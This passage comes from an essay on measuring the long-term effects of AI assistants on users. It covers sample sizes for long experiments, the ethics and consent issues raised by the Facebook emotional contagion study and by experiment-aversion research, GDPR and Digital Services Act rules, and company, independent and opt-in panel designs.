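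These results mostly concern whether early use of a product predicts later use, and only over a couple of months. The exceptions Sigerson and colleagues list are more relevant to advice, because several involve the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks, but had gained watch time by three months.

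The workshop also found that an elaborate index seldom works better than an early version of the same measure. This suggests asking users after a month the same question that the developer will ask after a year. That is simple and worth trying, but some outcomes have no early version, such as whether someone is still in a job a year later.

### Longer, narrower and pooled tests

A long holdout can make the effect larger by combining the effects of several updates. If ten successive updates each make people 0.01 standard deviations worse off, the total is 0.10, which takes only 1,570 people per arm to detect instead of 157,000. But the developer wouldn't know which update caused the harm, and helpful updates would hide harmful ones. A long test also includes occasional users, whom a one-week test tends to miss. *SQR* (2018), on how companies release new features, warns that most long holdouts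 end without anyone learning anything, and advises running one only to answer a clear question.

Restricting the test to people with a relevant decision greatly reduces the number of respondents needed. In the example where one user in twenty has such a decision, the number falls from 63 million to 157,000 per arm. The developer still has to screen about 20 users to find each eligible person, so the total number of users needed falls by a factor of 20, not 400. If the classifier makes mistakes and half of the people it selects have no job offer, the average effect halves and the test needs four times as many people.

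Rare harms are much harder to detect. If one user in a thousand is vulnerable to a fault, an arm of 12 million contains 12,000 such people, of whom 240 would respond at a 2% response rate. The minimum detectable effect is then about 0.26 standard deviations, almost as large as the benefit of an average psychological intervention. A developer could miss serious harm to these users unless it persuaded many more of them to take part.

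Public records can replace the survey for some outcomes. Jones and colleagues used voting records to detect a 0.24-percentage-point rise in turnout among Facebook users. That is only about 0.005 standard deviations, far too small for most surveys to detect, but the records didn't depend on anyone answering questions. Few of the things people ask an assistant about leave a public record, though, and matching users to job or health records would be much more intrusive.

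Pooling tests may be the most promising way to detect small effects. *Multibrand geographic experiments* (2016) shows that averaging the results of 30 advertising experiments reduces the standard error by a factor of about √30, or 5.5. Thirty tests with 12,000 answers per arm would lower the minimum detectable effect from 0.036 to about 0.007, if each test used different people. All 30 would have to change the same thing, such as how many questions the assistant asks before it gives advice. From the average, the developer could learn whether that change helps people, but not whether any one version was good.

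A developer could also pool tests to learn which early measures predict later outcomes, as *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) does with many weak experiments. This avoids relying on correlations between different people. But if chance puts more cheerful people in one arm, both the early and the later measure will rise there, and the two will seem related even when no version had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe one solution, which is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and take the early effect from one half and the later effect from the other, so that the chance errors are independent.

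Both uses of pooling require finished long experiments, at least one for every early measure in the index. Sigerson and colleagues report that many organizations have too few. Companies also stop obviously bad changes early, so the experiments that run to the end provide little evidence about harm. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a shared library of indices that have correctly predicted later results. Developers of assistants would have to run the first long experiments that measure later outcomes before such a library could include indices for their products.

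## Who may run such experiments, and with what consent

To run the first long-term experiments on user outcomes, developers would have to track users' health, jobs and relationships. Some people think no company should do that, however carefully it stores the data.

### Sensitive data and the power to steer

Users already tell assistants a lot about their health and marriages, but they choose what to mention. An outcome experiment would ask them about these subjects on a schedule and link their answers to their chats. It would also collect information about people who never agreed to take part, such as a husband whose wife reports on their marriage.

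The more serious worry is what the developer would learn. A developer that tests return visits learns how to bring people back, while one that runs an outcome experiment could learn which answers make people leave a job, stop taking a medicine or forgive a brother, and which kinds of people are easiest to influence. It could use that knowledge to help users, or sell it to a recruiter who wants more applicants. Users would have trouble noticing, because each sees only her own conversations. Developers also have a growing commercial reason to influence users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) mention in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI had recently opened ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe.

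Participants' consent doesn't remove the worry that the company might use what it learns from them to steer later users. A woman who agrees to answer questions about her own job can't consent on behalf of those users.

Supporters reply that developers already assign users to different versions. If one version gives worse advice about marriage, some marriages will suffer whether or not anyone measures the effect, and not measuring it only keeps it unknown. In a 2019 talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer goes further, arguing that organizations that control randomization often have an ethical obligation to use it to find out what their policies do.

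The reply is right about assignment, but it doesn't address the data and power a developer gains by asking users about their lives. A developer that never asks about marriages has no answers to leak or exploit. The reply also applies only to versions the developer would have tested anyway. If a developer wrote a version that discouraged people from changing jobs, just to see how many would stay, the experiment would be the only reason they were exposed to it. Keeping people on one version for six months instead of a week also needs its own justification.

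### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute over consent to a platform experiment concerns a study on Facebook during one week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether the posts of 689,003 people who used Facebook in English became more or less cheerful when their friends' posts did.

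Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one matching word from a standard list. Facebook hid some of the positive posts from one group's News Feeds and some of the negative posts from another's. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

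The researchers then counted emotional words in what participants wrote. The table gives the change in the share of words, in percentage points, with the size of the effect in standard deviations (d):

| Posts hidden | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

These effects are very small. Participants wrote fewer than 200 words each on average that week, so the largest effect was a change of roughly one positive word for every five or six people. People also wrote about 3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts. Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, and estimate that even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. But they measured words, and a person may write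 cheerfully to match her friends without feeling happier.

Facebook did not ask the participants for specific consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Few people would recognize that as consent to this experiment, and Facebook added research to the uses listed in the policy only in May 2012, four months afterwards. Two of the three researchers had worked at Cornell University, but its ethics board decided that the study fell outside the university's Human Research Protection Program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

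In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, written after a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish but regretted that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Facebook's 2010 voting experiment drew much less protest, although it included nearly ninety times as many people. The public seems to object more to attempts to make people sadder than to attempts to make them vote.

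The study was also partly an ordinary product test, because Facebook wanted to know whether emotional posts were more engaging. If the company had kept the result to itself, there would probably have been no outcry, so other companies could easily have concluded that its mistake was publishing.

### Whether people object to experiments as such

The public may dislike an experiment even when it accepts each of the options being compared. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce infections. Some participants read that he prints safety precautions on doctors' badges, others that he puts them on posters, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate)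 to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

A smaller effect also appeared outside hospitals, in six of seven further scenarios on subjects such as self-driving cars and retirement plans. In four of the studies, 18% of participants who had read about an experiment complained in their explanations that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy, although the director hadn't asked anyone's permission for the policy either.

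Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed the statistics. Their objection is that averages can suggest a dislike of experiments that no individual has. Suppose each person rates an experiment exactly as highly as whichever of its two policies she likes less:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the people | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The other half | 3 | 5 | 3 |
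| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The experiment's average rating is one point below that of either policy, even though each person rates it the same as one of the two policies. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this, the aversion to experiments disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested.

The original team answered by asking each person to rate both the policies and the experiment, so that individual views did not have to be inferred from averages. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) found that people often disapproved of an experiment while approving of both things it compared. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original result but not six variations on it, and concluded that the aversion is neither general nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas,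 Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the variations had changed too much, for instance by using six measures of approval instead of one.

Some people evidently object to experiments as such, but how many depends on the scenario and on how researchers ask. None of the scenarios described here involved a chatbot. The complaints about consent are the most useful finding for a developer, because the developer can address them by asking users for consent first.

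### Private experiments under US rules

American law mostly lets companies decide whether to run such experiments and what consent to seek. The Common Rule, the main set of federal rules on research with human subjects, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and research at institutions that have agreed to follow it. A routine test to choose a version may not meet its definition of research, which is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Verma confirmed that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

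Maryland is an exception because it applies the federal standards to all human-subjects research in the state, whoever pays for it. The Food and Drug Administration also has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, which could apply if a developer tested an assistant as a treatment for depression.

Experiments with a university partner often get an ethics review, but the result can depend on who handles the data. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19* used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare vaccination messages in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's board found the study exempt and approved it without consent, because Meta gave the researchers only totals. Sharing only totals protects privacy but does not change what the people in the experiment saw.

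Even under the Common Rule, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver wouldn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research couldn't practicably be done without it. Researchers who plan to survey people six months later would have trouble meeting the last condition, since they could also contact those people to ask for consent.

### Health and similar data under EU law

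The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and universities. Article 9 prohibits processing data on health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and a few other subjects, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent for a stated purpose. Another covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned.

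The list covers whether someone's depression lifted, but not whether she kept a job or likes her manager. A developer could therefore record those facts about her work under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which still require a legal basis. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that the protection for facts on the list extends to information from which someone could infer them. A classifier that searches chats for people considering an operation is therefore likely to process health data before anyone has answered a survey. Asking for consent before the search, as in the job-offer design, avoids this problem.

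The GDPR makes it easier to measure how much people use an assistant than whether it helps them. A developer can often justify counting visits as part of running its service, but would normally need explicit consent to record whether those visits made someone less anxious. This is a sensible rule for sensitive data, but companies can also use it as an excuse not to measure whether their assistants help people.

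### What outside researchers may request about ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders a way to examine large online services. It places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The extra duties apply to ChatGPT only from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

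Article 40 provides two kinds of access:

- Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data that isn't public, to study systemic risks in the EU or to check whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. They must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the company's home country decides, which for OpenAI is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
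- Under Article 40(12), a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can get data that is already publicly accessible. That is much less useful for a chatbot, because conversations are mostly private.

The Commission's 2025 regulation on the procedure lists A/B test results as an example of the data vetted researchers can apply for. A researcher could therefore ask OpenAI for its test results on a version's effect on users.

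The first limit on what she would learn is that the designation may not cover ordinary chat. OpenAI's count of 159.1 million EU users is for ChatGPT's search function. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives an election example: the DSA should cover a request to name the local candidates, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Advice on a job offer that involves no web search could also fall outside the DSA's coverage.

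Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, makes a similar argument about the chatbot Grok, which the social network X left out of three annual risk reports. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026), OpenAI calls the regulated service "ChatGPT search", so the company may prefer the narrow reading.

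Even if the DSA covered every conversation, Article 40 would still give researchers access only to data that a company already has. They can't use it to assign users to versions or to make OpenAI survey anyone a year later, so if OpenAI has never measured later outcomes, researchers won't find any in its data.

Access can also be slow. According to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one nonprofit access to public data before the Hungarian elections. Platforms judge requests for public data themselves, so the regulator's role in requests for non-public data may make that data easier to get from an unwilling company.

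### Why a company might stop looking

An outcome experiment can help a company improve its product, but if it finds harm, people suing the company can obtain the results. OpenAI, which already faces wrongful-death lawsuits, would have to expect lawyers to read any study of its users' mental health.

Allegations against Meta suggest that a company may withhold unfavorable research on its own products. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a filing in litigation that American school districts had brought against Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study, Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the work instead of publishing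 it and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by media coverage of the company, while its researchers privately told a senior executive that the findings were valid.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He also accused the plaintiffs of relying on selected quotations and said Meta had worked for years to protect teenagers. The filing is the plaintiffs' account, based on documents they chose to quote.

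A serious weakness of the method is that people know when they have stopped using Facebook, so someone who has read that it is bad for her may report feeling better because she expects to. Allcott and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness, but it also found a small improvement in mood, so Meta's result was probably not due to chance. Expectations would matter less in a comparison of two assistant versions, since users usually don't know which version they have, and a developer would therefore find it harder to dismiss an adverse result.

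Meta took part in both deactivation studies, which date from 2020. Only one was made public, and outside academics had the final say over its text.

Regulators can give companies a stronger reason to measure harm. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, how they test and monitor for harm before and after release, especially to children and teenagers, and how they use what people say in conversations. A company with precise figures on engagement but none on harm would look bad.

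The FTC issued its orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and the orders don't require any company to run an experiment. They focus on companionship and young people, so a developer could answer them all without knowing anything about adults who asked for career advice.

Lawmakers could instead reduce the legal risk developers face if they discover that their products harm users. American hospitals can report errors to patient safety organizations under a federal law that keeps many of the reports out of court. Similar protection might persuade developers to look for harm, but it could deprive an injured user of the best evidence for her case. Limiting the protection to results developers publish promptly would weaken that objection, although she would probably still want the internal records.

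### Three ways to run the experiment

The table compares a company that runs its own experiments and publishes them, independent researchers who work with the company, and a panel of volunteers whom researchers recruit themselves:

| | Company-run, published | Independent researchers with access | Opt-in panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns versions | The developer | The developer, to an agreed plan | The researchers |
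| Who holds the outcome data | The developer | Ideally the researchers or a survey firm | The researchers |
| Who decides what to publish | The developer | The researchers | The researchers |
| Can it test an unreleased version? | Yes | If the developer agrees | If the developer supplies it |
| Example | Kramer and colleagues | Allcott and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |

The first arrangement is the quickest and can reach the most users, but it depends on a company publishing results that may hurt it. Announcing each experiment publicly before it begins would help, because outsiders would notice if no result appeared. US law already requires this for many drug trials. However, a developer that holds all the data also has the most power to steer people, so this arrangement does the least to address the original objection.

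Independent researchers solve the publication problem if their contract gives them the final say over what is published. They still depend on the company to invite them and to tell them what data exists. Michael Wagner, who observed Meta's 2020 election project as an outsider, called this arrangement "independence by permission". The EU's Digital Services Act removes the need for that permission in some cases, but only for existing data.

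A panel needs the least cooperation from developers. Researchers can recruit and pay volunteers and randomly assign them to models that anyone can use. Kirk and colleagues could even set how warm the model was in their trial, because its weights were open. But researchers can't test the version a developer is about to release unless the developer provides it. Panels are also small. By the sample-size formula, 10,000 volunteers in two equal arms could detect a difference of about 0.056 standard deviations, nearly the effect of six weeks off Facebook. That may be enough to compare a very warm assistant with a cold one, but the effects of two successive releases probably differ by less. The volunteers may also differ from ordinary users, as in any opt-in study.

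For a release decision, a mixture of the three seems better than any one alone. The developer would recruit and assign users as in the job-offer design. The survey firm would keep the users' names, outside researchers would analyze and publish the results, and the developer would see only the averages for each arm. This reverses Meta's arrangement with the vaccination researchers, who got totals while Meta kept the individual data.

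This would resolve most of the concern about sensitive data, though the developer would still hold the chats. It would do less to limit the developer's power, because the developer could still learn from an average which version led more people to quit their jobs. But if the result is public, users and regulators at least know what to look for in the next release.
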